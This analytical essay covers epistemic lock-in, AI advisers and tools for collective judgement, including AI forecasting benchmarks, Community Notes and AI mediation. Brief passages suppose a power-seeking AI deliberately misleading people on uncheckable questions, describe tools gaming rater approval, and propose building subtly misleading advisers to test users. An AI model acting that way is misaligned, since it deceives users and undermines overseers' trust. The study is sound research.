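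Societies also change because children don't inherit all of their parents' values. This could stop if people chose what their successors want, which they could do for AI systems and perhaps eventually for their own children. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him wouldn't need to watch them. Such design fixes values more directly than beliefs. Designers could also give their creations false beliefs, but any being that can gather evidence might notice the error, so they would probably have to make it uninterested in the subject as well.

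Only self-modification locks in a factual belief directly, as when the religious zealot from earlier makes himself certain that his faith is true. This would be easiest for digital people, because a good enough understanding of the code or network that holds their beliefs would allow precise edits. MacAskill expects people other than zealots to be tempted too, since communities might press members to prove their loyalty by making themselves unable to accept views the community finds repugnant. Someone could also adopt a desire that protects itself, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire.

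Editing a person's mind to make them certain of a belief would stop them from learning from evidence, but it wouldn't stop anyone from editing their mind again. The belief is secure only if nobody with access to the person's mind, including the person, wants to change it. It would also matter little to the rest of the world unless people who had done this to themselves held power for a very long time.

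MacAskill's remaining reasons concern disruption from outside. New technology has often upset the existing order, but this would end once a society had invented nearly everything it could. Better forecasting would also protect the society from floods, epidemics and its leaders' own blunders. Both changes would mainly protect whoever is in charge. The first may even favor true beliefs, because a society that has discovered everything it can would presumably know the answers to most factual questions, whatever its members are told.

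Concentrated power would remove competition. A world dictator would never have to hear an opposing view or justify himself to anyone, so his moral opinions could stay as they were when he took over, along with any factual mistakes that nobody dared to mention. Even without a dictator, control of territory could become fixed if defending it became permanently much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks this might be true of star systems, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. People in each territory could still change their beliefs, but no outside power could invade to end a disastrous error, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945.

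### Entrenchment in stages

A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. Suppose a new world government is very likely to stay in power for 10 years. During that time it finds ways to secure another 20 years, and during those 20 it finds ways to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent.

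Some invented probabilities show why this differs from the constant r in the table. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage has a 10% chance of failure. Ten stages last 10 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10,230 years, and the regime survives them all with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. At a constant yearly risk of about 1%, as in the first decade, it would have almost no chance of lasting that long. But the regime still falls eventually, because every new stage carries the same 10% risk. To have a chance of lasting forever, it would also have to reduce the risk per stage. If the chance of failure halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

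No regime has gone through enough stages to show that the risk would keep falling. MacAskill's own historical example spans only about 250 years. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values survive in modified form. He thinks they could last for an extremely long time if the United States is the first to develop superintelligence and AI then enforces institutions based on them.

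The argument also fits power much better than beliefs. Someone who holds power for a decade can spend that decade preparing to keep it for the next. A false belief can't preserve itself this way, so it can reach escape velocity only if powerful people have a reason to protect it, for example because their claim to rule depends on it.

### One third of the variance

MacAskill thinks enough will be settled this century to reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. He expects most of that reduction to come from something other than human extinction or AI takeover.

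If every possible future were rated for how good it is, the variance would measure how widely those ratings are spread. He estimates that knowing everything that had happened by 2100 would, on average, still leave about two thirds of that variance. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, would shrink by only about 18%. So although he takes lock-in this seriously, he expects most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be to remain in 2100.

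The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement, not derived from a model, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. It covers every cause, including who settles space and which country becomes dominant. More than half of the third comes from causes other than extinction and takeover, but he does not say how much of that involves mistaken beliefs, so the figure can't be used as an estimate of epistemic lock-in.

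### Can a ruler afford to be wrong?

To stay in power for thousands of years, a regime has to understand its enemies, its technology and its own subjects very well. A regime that believes false things might therefore seem bound to give up its errors or fall.

But competition mostly selects against practical errors. A ruler with a 0.0001% chance of losing power each year would reign for a million years on average. If he badly underestimates a rival's forces, and this adds a 2% yearly chance of losing power in a war, his average reign falls to about 50 years. If he instead wrongly believes that the digital minds who work for him can't suffer, and he has designed them never to rebel, his average reign is still a million years. The mistake may even help him, since he saves the money he would have spent on their welfare.

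In the German towns too, hostility may have lasted longest where it did the least economic harm. Voigtländer and Voth think antisemitism survived even where it brought no economic benefit, but the link with past antisemitism did not hold in trading cities, where hostility to outsiders was presumably bad for business. They regard this as qualified support for theories in which parents consider practical advantage when they pass on attitudes. Migration could explain the same pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

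Even a false belief that does little harm by itself is hard to isolate from related beliefs and decisions. A ruler who has convinced himself that God protects his army may start wars he would otherwise have avoided. One who bans research into which minds are conscious may also ban some of the neuroscience his doctors need. He could avoid such problems by leaving these matters to better-informed advisers, like the company owner who hands his decisions to AI. But then people in his own government would know the correct answer, and his mistake would last only until he, or someone able to overrule him, decided to ask them.

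## Which beliefs would stay open to correction?

An adviser can correct a ruler only if the adviser knows the right answer or can find it out. Finding out the size of a rival's army isn't hard, because spies can count tanks, but nobody has an equivalent way to find out whether a digital mind suffers. How long an error could last therefore depends heavily on what it is about.

### Why most errors might not last

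Failure corrects errors more dependably than anything else. A useless drug won't work however many people trust it, and if an engineer overestimates the strength of a beam, the bridge collapses. AI may learn fastest where failure is easy to see. Forethought thinks AI coding agents are so good partly because developers can check whether a program works.

Rival sources are another safeguard. A government can silence its own newspapers but not those of other countries, and a company that slants its chatbot can't slant its competitors'. How much this helps depends on whether the rivals make different mistakes. Suppose five AI advisers each have a 70% chance of correctly answering a yes-or-no question that seems evenly balanced. If they err independently and all five agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, about 69 to 1. If all five learned their answer from the same unreliable website,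 the odds are only 7 to 3. Rival models are therefore a good check on one company's bias but not on errors in the material they all train on.

People also adapt when information gets worse. Forethought points out that they lose trust and find new ways to judge what is true, much as an editor who has printed a faked photograph asks for the original file next time. People are also hard to mislead for long, at least in experiments, where most of the effect of talking to an AI faded within months.

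AI could even make good advice widely available. Much useful knowledge stays inside specialist communities, and Forethought expects AI to spread it to everyone else far more quickly. A patient in a small town could then get roughly the answer a leading specialist would give. If customers paid for accuracy, competing models might converge on expert opinion, and so might their users. AI did talk people out of conspiracy theories in the persuasion experiments, but the same models could argue for the theories about as effectively. Because researchers chose what the chatbots argued for, these experiments don't show whether everyday use moves people toward accurate beliefs or away from them.

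Forethought replies that AI may remove two limits, human effort and human speed. Limited effort affects good conditions as well as bad ones. Keeping standards high means watching for new ways to erode them, and people have little incentive to do that while everything seems to be working. With cheap automated labour, people could keep pushing for good or bad conditions for much longer.

A rough calculation shows why it matters how fast institutions adapt. If they need three years to learn to deal with a new kind of deception, and a new kind appears every ten years, they face an unsolved one about 30% of the time. If a new kind appears every six months, they face about six at once. But if AI also cuts that learning time to three months, they face one about half the time. Forethought and a sceptic therefore disagree mostly about whether defenders would speed up as much as attackers. A company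 can update a spam filter overnight, but courts and schools take much longer to change their rules.

Forethought admits that its argument from speed may apply better to worsening than to improvement. In its example of improvement, people routinely use tools that flag loaded language. Politicians adapt by choosing subtler words, but the public is still better off without the crudest rhetoric. The tools help even though they don't improve faster than politicians adapt. If that is typical, the argument is mainly a reason to fear decline, and hopes of runaway improvement need separate support, such as evidence that the tools are harder to defeat than to build. Forethought says it has not explored this question deeply.

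The reply also works better against some corrective forces than others. AI can outpace editors and regulators, but it can't make a useless drug work by promoting it faster. It could still keep people from learning that the drug failed.

### From next month to 2100

The questions below run from those with good independent checks to those with none that people agree on.

| Question | What would expose a wrong answer | How soon | What could get in the way |
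|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win next month's election? | The result | Weeks | Convincing false reports of the result |
| Does this drug prolong life? | A randomised trial | Months or years | Patients never hear of the trial, or distrust it |
| Did this policy reduce crime? | A comparison with similar places | Years | No two places are quite alike |
| How many people will be alive in 2100? | A count in 2100 | Decades | People act on the forecast long before then |
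| Is this AI conscious? | Nothing that people agree on | Unknown | Each theory of consciousness implies a different test |
| Is it wrong to create minds that enjoy serving us? | Nothing that people agree on | Unknown | People may agree on every fact and still disagree |

One good check rarely shows whom to trust, so the number of checks matters too. If one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and their mistakes are independent, each must answer about 180 questions before the expected gap between their scores is twice its standard error. Users could tell them apart in about six months if they checked one question a day, but it would take about 180 years if the questions were about major reforms that happen once a year.

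Near-term forecasts can cause the outcomes they predict if people trust them too much. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Forethought thinks this problem would become serious only if people trusted AI forecasters a great deal, which leaves plenty of time to prepare.

Policies are harder to judge than drugs because a government usually can't assign its laws at random. If crime falls by 10% after a reform and by 8% in neighbouring regions that changed nothing, the reform's supporters can credit it with the whole drop. Its opponents can subtract the 8 points and attribute the other 2 to a change in how the police record crimes. Each side's AI adviser could defend its account without stating anything false. More data would slowly narrow the range of defensible answers, but both accounts might stay within it.

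The forecast for 2100 has a definite right answer, but we will learn it too late for it to be useful. Forethought suggests in a footnote that epistemic misalignment could appear in such cases too, because developers don't know how to train or evaluate a system for them. One partial remedy is to train a model only on text from before, say, 1950 and then have it forecast the year 2000. But this test draws on a single history, in which one surprise, such as the end of the Cold War, can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. It also can't show whether methods that worked for the twentieth century would work for a century with transformative AI.

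For the last two rows, more time may not help. People have often corrected moral errors because those they harmed protested, went on strike or organised. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that this won't work for everyone. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest or organise. People could also design digital minds that never complain and that truly enjoy servitude, which might still be wrong. Because we would have designed them to be content, their contentment would be weak evidence that we were treating them well.

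### Answers that only seem good

Epistemic misalignment is most likely on questions like these, where users can't see that a tool has misled them. Forethought expects most AI tools to become fairly useful before misalignment matters, since the underlying models already show reasonable judgement. Making a tool excellent is harder, because developers then need some way to tell better answers from worse ones.

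Developers can measure a forecasting tool's accuracy, but for a tool that does conceptual research, such as clarifying what it means for a machine to suffer, they may have only people's opinions of its answers. If raters prefer elegant but unsound answers to clumsy but sound ones, each round of training makes the tool's answers more elegant, and its rising score looks like progress. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

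Without a way to check a tool's answers, people may be unable to build a strong one, which would be disappointing but not dangerous. The lack of a check is dangerous if their methods are good enough to produce a powerful tool but aim it slightly wrong. Such a tool could do harm even without hidden goals. If an AI also wanted power, it could deliberately mislead people on exactly the questions where they couldn't check its answers.

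Developers could ask human experts to judge the answers, but this becomes relatively expensive once AI does the rest of the work at a tiny fraction of the cost. Developers will then be tempted to use AI judges instead. Forethought calls this a regress problem, because small errors in the first judge might shrink or compound as each system trains the next. Forethought says it doesn't have a clear picture of the solution.

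### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Wei Dai has written for years about a deeper version of this problem in metaphilosophy, the study of what people are doing when they do philosophy and what makes some of it good. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what we do with questions for which we have no established method. It is very slow, but people seem able to apply it to almost anything, and it sometimes produces a faster method, as when philosophers worked out logic and the principles of science.

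In mathematics, a proof settles an argument, and people who could never have found the proof can still check it line by line. In philosophy, people can answer every argument with another, and there may be no point at which the question is settled. Dai compares this to a theoretical computer that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer has solved a problem once it stops revising and its answer is correct, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is final.

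Someone might try to train an AI to imitate this process. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in light of past arguments. An AI could perhaps learn to evaluate arguments from examples. But there are few examples of how people come up with good new ideas, and the gradual changes happen in thinkers' heads, where nobody can record them. A developer might leave those two parts out and just search for the arguments that the trained evaluator rates highest.

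Dai grants that this could turn out well, but objects that we couldn't know, because the imitation might agree with good philosophers on every question they have settled and then reach a quite different answer on the next one. We can't rule that out because we don't understand what the missing parts contribute.

One reader proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning left out of their training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could start to trust them. Dai answered that there may be whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody would know to test the models on them. The models' agreement would also be weaker evidence that they were right if they had all learned from the same books.

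In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI doing philosophy to image generators drawing hands, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Developers had too few good examples of hands, just as they have too little good philosophy. Hands are easier to fix, though, because anyone can spot a sixth finger and developers can photograph more hands. Dai later commented that AI had become much better at drawing them, as one would expect when feedback is so easy to get.

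A reader objected that people would also notice if an AI was bad at philosophy, and would refuse to hand it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. This seems right about obvious incompetence, but less convincing about fluent arguments with a subtle flaw, since philosophers disagree about which arguments are flawed. The reader also asked why philosophy was more worrying than economic policies that look good but aren't. Dai replied that we can probably recover from bad economic policies. He is more worried that people might permanently lock in their current values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology.

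In a comment on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), one reader suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. The same reader thought people reason badly in long abstract chains, and would learn more by building companies and institutions that can fail. Dai agreed that there might be no correct way, and wished more people would study the possibility. Another reader saw it as a reason for urgency, because if there is nothing for AI to discover, people have to decide which ways of thinking they endorse before they delegate to something smarter. Learning by doing could clear up many confusions about how people behave, but running a company successfully won't reveal whether its AI workers suffer.

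### Using the questions we can check

Others think AI can be trusted with some questions that nobody can check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI would probably get closer than humans do even if they couldn't. Humans already know some things they can't verify, such as that a star still exists after leaving the observable universe. Evolution didn't select people for being right about such things. They became good at reasoning in general, and some philosophical ability came with it, so the same might happen with AI.

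The essay's most promising plan comes from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. The developers would test them on questions with known answers in fields like maths, physics and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

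This would weed out methods that are bad at everything, but it might not distinguish between two that predict physics experiments equally well. Suppose the intuition that only living things can feel pain counts as evidence under one method and as prejudice under the other. No result in physics bears on that intuition, so the test would rank the methods equally, yet they could give opposite answers about digital minds. The essay concedes that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. It expresses the hope that superintelligent AI would at least lack ordinary human biases, such as our difficulty in grasping very large numbers.

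Its other main proposal is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without rewarding them for agreement, until some AIs were better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. If each step had a 95% chance of working, and nobody could detect a failure, all twenty steps in a chain of twenty generations would work only about 36% of the time. In a Forethought podcast about such ideas, Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Another worry raised in the podcast was that people could lock in something mediocre if they reject moral conclusions that strike them as weird. For example, a panel of respectable Europeans in 1700 would probably have marked down an argument for votes for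 women.

The human graders may also be a less reliable starting point than they appear. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai argues that people are bad at philosophy and, worse, don't realise it. Ord, commenting on the post, was sympathetic but not sure what "humans are bad at philosophy" could mean. The question is fair, because calling someone bad at a subject normally requires a standard, and Dai's problem is hard because there is no agreed standard.

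Either plan would be more persuasive if very different methods reached the same answer, and Bentham's Bulldog recommends trusting AI mainly where they do. AI would certainly get more philosophy done, but faster work need not bring agreement. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that AI could affect the field as much as the invention of writing did, and will probably speed up its progress significantly. Yet writing has preserved thousands of years of philosophical argument, and most of it remains unsettled.

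### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

People might correct their moral mistakes by thinking about them for longer, with help from superintelligent AI. This doesn't require objective moral facts. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) explains that someone who rejects such facts can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. If nearly everyone reached the same view through such reflection, an early mistake would be much less likely to last.

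Moorhouse and MacAskill see some grounds for hope. Many moral disputes are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI should be good at resolving such disputes and at pointing out plain errors of logic. People in very different cultures already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good.

They doubt that this agreement would survive, because it comes partly from health and wealth being useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both build hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would see little value in them. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government,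 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

The growing support for democracy and equality over the past few centuries is weak evidence for the same reason. People with modern values naturally see a trend towards those values as progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the trend might have been an accident of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War and the Cold War, or that such values may have spread because they suit an industrial economy. If the industrial economy drove the trend, it might stop once human labour loses its value.

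They then consider what would happen if there are objective moral facts. The truth might strike most people as alien, much as our concerns about online privacy would have baffled a Sumerian priest. People could learn it and not care, or, if believing it would force them to care, they might prefer not to find out. The second case is worse for correction because people would have a reason to avoid the evidence.

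If there are no such facts, people have less reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who want as much pleasure in the universe as possible would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If they had an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, independently, they would agree on all ten only about 11% of the time. They would also need to reflect in compatible ways, for example by agreeing roughly on how much weight to give intuition and simplicity. Reflection may even depend on the order in which people learn things, as a reader of Dai's 2026 post pointed out, because what they read first affects how they understand what they read later.

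However, Moorhouse and MacAskill require people to agree so closely that they want almost exactly the same ideal future. People could fall far short of that and still agree to stop torturing digital minds, if they agreed that those minds could suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect different moral views to share their most urgent priorities, such as curing easily curable diseases. So their argument gives little reason to think that gross moral errors would last. It gives more reason to think that people would keep disagreeing about the best use of distant galaxies, and that no amount of advice would show who was wrong.

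They also suggest that reflection could stop early. Some false ideas, which they call "epistemic black holes", might be so catchy that merely considering one makes a person likely to adopt it, and might also discourage any further change of mind. They mention this only briefly and offer no evidence that such ideas exist, though a cult that teaches its members to distrust all critics is a mild version.

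Dai hopes that people have, somewhat mysteriously, become better at these questions over a very long time, and could continue to improve if nobody gained the power to derail the process for good. Ord agrees, and would be cautious about formal schemes to speed up the process because they might make it easier to get stuck. One reader suggested that the progress came from many people with different blind spots correcting one another, and worried that a few widely used AI models would dominate the conversation. Dai adds that in the early stages there seems to be no way to ensure that the process stays on course, or that people won't end it too soon because they are convinced they have finished.

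## Which tools and institutions improve collective judgement, and how well do they work?

AI could improve collective judgement by checking claims, scoring predictions and finding common ground between opponents, provided people with different blind spots keep correcting one another. It could also weaken that mutual correction if everyone relied on the same AI checker.

These tools also differ in whom they help. Forethought distinguishes work that raises the floor, by improving everyone's judgement, from work that raises the ceiling, by improving the clearest thinking. A correction under a misleading post may help a million readers slightly, while a private forecasting service may help one minister a great deal. The forecasting service matters more if a few officials will decide how to treat digital minds, but public corrections matter too if voters can punish those officials for ignoring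 good advice.

### How AI forecasters work

Forecasting has the strongest evidence of these tools, because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

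Testing a forecaster takes many questions, and people write them slowly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) presents a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch in which AI agents search the web, write questions, and determine the outcomes several months later. The system produced 1,499 questions. The researchers estimate that about 96% of its questions are verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than that of Metaculus, a leading human-curated forecasting platform, and that it determines about 95% of outcomes correctly. More capable models forecast better, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179 (lower scores are better).

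If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who was certain and right every time would get a Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0, while one who always said 50% would still score 0.25. These errors therefore make good forecasters look closer to bad ones than they are, though they shouldn't often change which of them ranks higher.

The best AI forecasters work in several steps. For example, a system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

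Other companies add data that ordinary chatbots lack. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the start-up Mantic gives its system obscure paywalled datasets, and its rival Preseen is trying to score news pundits' records to decide whose views to use. Developers can also rerun a system on past events, giving it only information from before each event, to see whether different instructions would have helped. Excluding later information is hard because publishers sometimes update old articles in ways that reveal what happened next, as Finnveden noted in his 2024 overview for Forethought.

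### Have they caught up with the best people?

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software writes "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and often require judgement about one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically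 indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest to the superforecasters; if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 41% of the time. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so AI and people answered different questions, and comparing them requires statistical extrapolation. The institute warns that this becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets improving AI systems against a human baseline last updated two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but its objection is sound. Its post *What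 ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest time horizons.

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they received along with the questions. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had done worse on market questions than the price they were given. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still have appeared to beat it at the usual 5% level, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After that correction, none did better than the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Both may therefore owe much of their accuracy on these questions to the people who set the price.

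Live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its Pro Forecasters, a group of elite human forecasters, by mid-2027. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed. On 99 questions that both groups answered, a team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In individual scores, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot.

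Metaculus also found that adding bots to the team helped only up to a point. Teams of two to ten did about equally well, but larger ones did worse, and the team of all 173 was clearly weaker. A large group of AI advisers may therefore give a poor collective answer if most of them are mediocre.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The contest has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck plays a large part. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head competitions.

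Some developers have also made money on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch let its AI bet on questions where its forecast differed from the market price, and the $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how a typical user would do. These profits don't contradict Dominus, since a gambler can choose a few favourable bets while ForecastBench scores entrants on every question. Overall, the best AI systems now seem roughly as good as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months, though nobody has shown that they are better.

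### From accurate forecasts to better decisions

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out. AI that only matches their accuracy could therefore give many more people access to good forecasts. Metaculus has released Autocast, which will forecast any question a user asks. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes asking it about the chance of a war between the United States and China. He also asked whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100, a kind of question on which no forecaster has a track record.

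Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they chose one option over another. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expect gradual improvement, but think AI is still behind top superforecasters.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a recession will begin before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if it does, and a 20% chance otherwise. Whoever wins, the economy has a 90% chance of being weak next year if a recession has begun and a 10% chance if it hasn't. A perfect forecaster would give a 74% chance of a weak economy if the opposition wins and 26% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

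A forecaster can remove this illusion by accounting for the recession and every other fact that could affect both the election and the economy. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but not for AI. At least one company tries something like this, although no studies show how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to investigate, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

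AI forecasters also seem weak on AI itself, the subject that matters most for decisions about the transition to transformative AI. Every year, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated how fast the field would move. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. Some experts see these underestimates as one large correlated mistake rather than many separate ones. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly for AI.

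The main danger with long-range forecasts is misplaced trust. A tool could earn a deserved reputation by predicting next month's events, and people might then believe its forecasts about the next century. Finnveden proposes studying this risk with questions that resolve within a year. One group of researchers would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible, and others would test whether users noticed. If users accepted terrible forecasts in this test, they would have little reason to trust an adviser on questions that won't be resolved for decades. The same experiments could show which kinds of argument tend to lead people to accurate forecasts, which users could apply to longer-range questions.

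AI forecasts have already influenced some decisions, mostly in finance. Hedge funds tend to be the first buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts when they trade. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation and has worked for the British government. These examples show demand, but not that the forecasts helped anyone govern better. Human forecasting never became popular with decision-makers. Finnveden guesses that this is because good forecasting technique alone rarely lets an outsider outcompete an experienced professional, and professions change their habits slowly. He expects decision-makers to adopt AI more readily, partly because people already measure its performance with numbers.

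So far the benefits have gone mainly to those who can pay. One of Preseen's founders expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon, and ordinary investors who lack expensive tools to be unable to profit. Forecasters' public track records give some protection against trust lock-in, but many AI forecasters rely on the same few language models, so an error in those models could affect several competing forecasters at once.

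### Corrections that both camps find helpful

Most people will never consult a forecaster, but they do read social media. On X, users can correct posts by writing short Community Notes, and they can rate each other's notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The algorithm predicts how user u will rate note n as μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ. The average rating is μ, iᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and iₙ is how helpful people in general find the note. The last term measures how well the user's leaning (fᵤ) matches the note's slant (fₙ), both of which the algorithm infers from past ratings. A note needs a high iₙ to appear, so approval from one side isn't enough.

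Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate two notes. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve of the first note, it has 74 approvals. If 70% of each group approve of the second, it has 70. The first note would win a simple vote, but if both groups count equally, it has 50% approval and the second has 70%. Equal weighting therefore prevents the larger group from getting its preferred notes selected just by outnumbering the other.

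Community Notes appear to reduce sharing substantially when they are shown, but most never are. Longterm Wiki's *Community Notes for Everything* reports that retweets fall by 25–50% once a note appears, and that only 8.3% of notes are ever shown. These figures are only a rough guide because the wiki summarises other people's work. Many of the hidden notes presumably deserve to stay hidden, but the rule for showing notes also blocks accurate ones that one side dislikes.

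Delay reduces the benefit further. If a false post gets 80% of its retweets before a note appears, a note that halves the remaining 20% prevents only 10% of the total. AI could shorten the delay, because bots can draft notes much sooner than people can, though human raters still have to approve them. In late 2025, Forethought's *Design Sketches* reported that the first notes written by bots had appeared on X.

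Forethought would like such notes to appear across the internet, and estimates that good models could handle a tweet-length post for one to ten cents. It also suggests using a classifier to predict whether a wide range of readers would approve of a note, so that the note could go live before they rate it. Readers' actual reactions would then be used to check the prediction. This would save time but give more control to whoever runs the classifier. Bots that learn to win approval might also favour inoffensive corrections over more accurate ones.

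A drop in retweets is better evidence than a survey answer because it is a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show that readers believed the note or voted differently. Community Notes can help anyone who sees the post, including people who wouldn't have looked for a fact-check. Because a note needs support from raters who usually disagree, no single camp can become the official judge of truth. But this requirement doesn't protect against errors that every camp shares. If people across the political spectrum wrongly believed that digital minds could not suffer, they would probably rate a correct note on the subject as unhelpful.

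### Helping groups find common ground

AI can also mediate discussions between people who disagree. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group first wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common position, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Members criticised it, and the first model revised it.

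Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and views within the groups tended to converge. This shows that AI can write summaries of a disagreement that people find about as acceptable as a human mediator's, and perhaps slightly better. But the study measured only whether people liked the statements and agreed with one another. It did not test whether their shared position was right, and a group can reach agreement by leaving out an awkward fact.

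A more recent system has been tested for accuracy. Unanimous AI's *Hyperconnected Teams Outperform Prediction Markets by 7 Points in Forecasting Accuracy*, a press release about research with Carnegie Mellon University, describes teams of 25 to 30 sports fans who discussed basketball games for five minutes each. AI agents compared the fans' arguments and how strongly they felt, then turned the discussion into a probability.

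Unanimous AI, which sells the system, says that the teams beat the prediction market Polymarket and got 62% of their bets right. It considers 55% world-class for bets that adjust for the stronger team. How impressive this is depends on the number of games. Someone guessing at random would get at least 62% right about 6% of the time over 50 games, but less than 0.1% of the time over 200. The result may also not carry over to arguments about immigration, where people have more reason than basketball fans to resist the other side's evidence.

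Neither experiment tested whether a parliament or a company would act on a group's conclusions. Such tools could raise the minimum standard of judgement if ordinary citizens used them in large numbers, or the highest standard if they helped a cabinet or a board think. Either way, the greatest danger is a mediator that controls which arguments people hear. Any one group would find it hard to notice a slight slant in what the mediator passes on, and the same slant in thousands of groups could lead them all to the same conclusion. This would be less likely if participants could read the original opinions and different groups used different models.

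### Where claims come from and who keeps their word

A reader who responded to Forethought's work argued that AI's biggest contribution to public knowledge may be clerical work. Most of what people know reaches them through a long series of retellings, and AI could trace each one back to its source with little effort.

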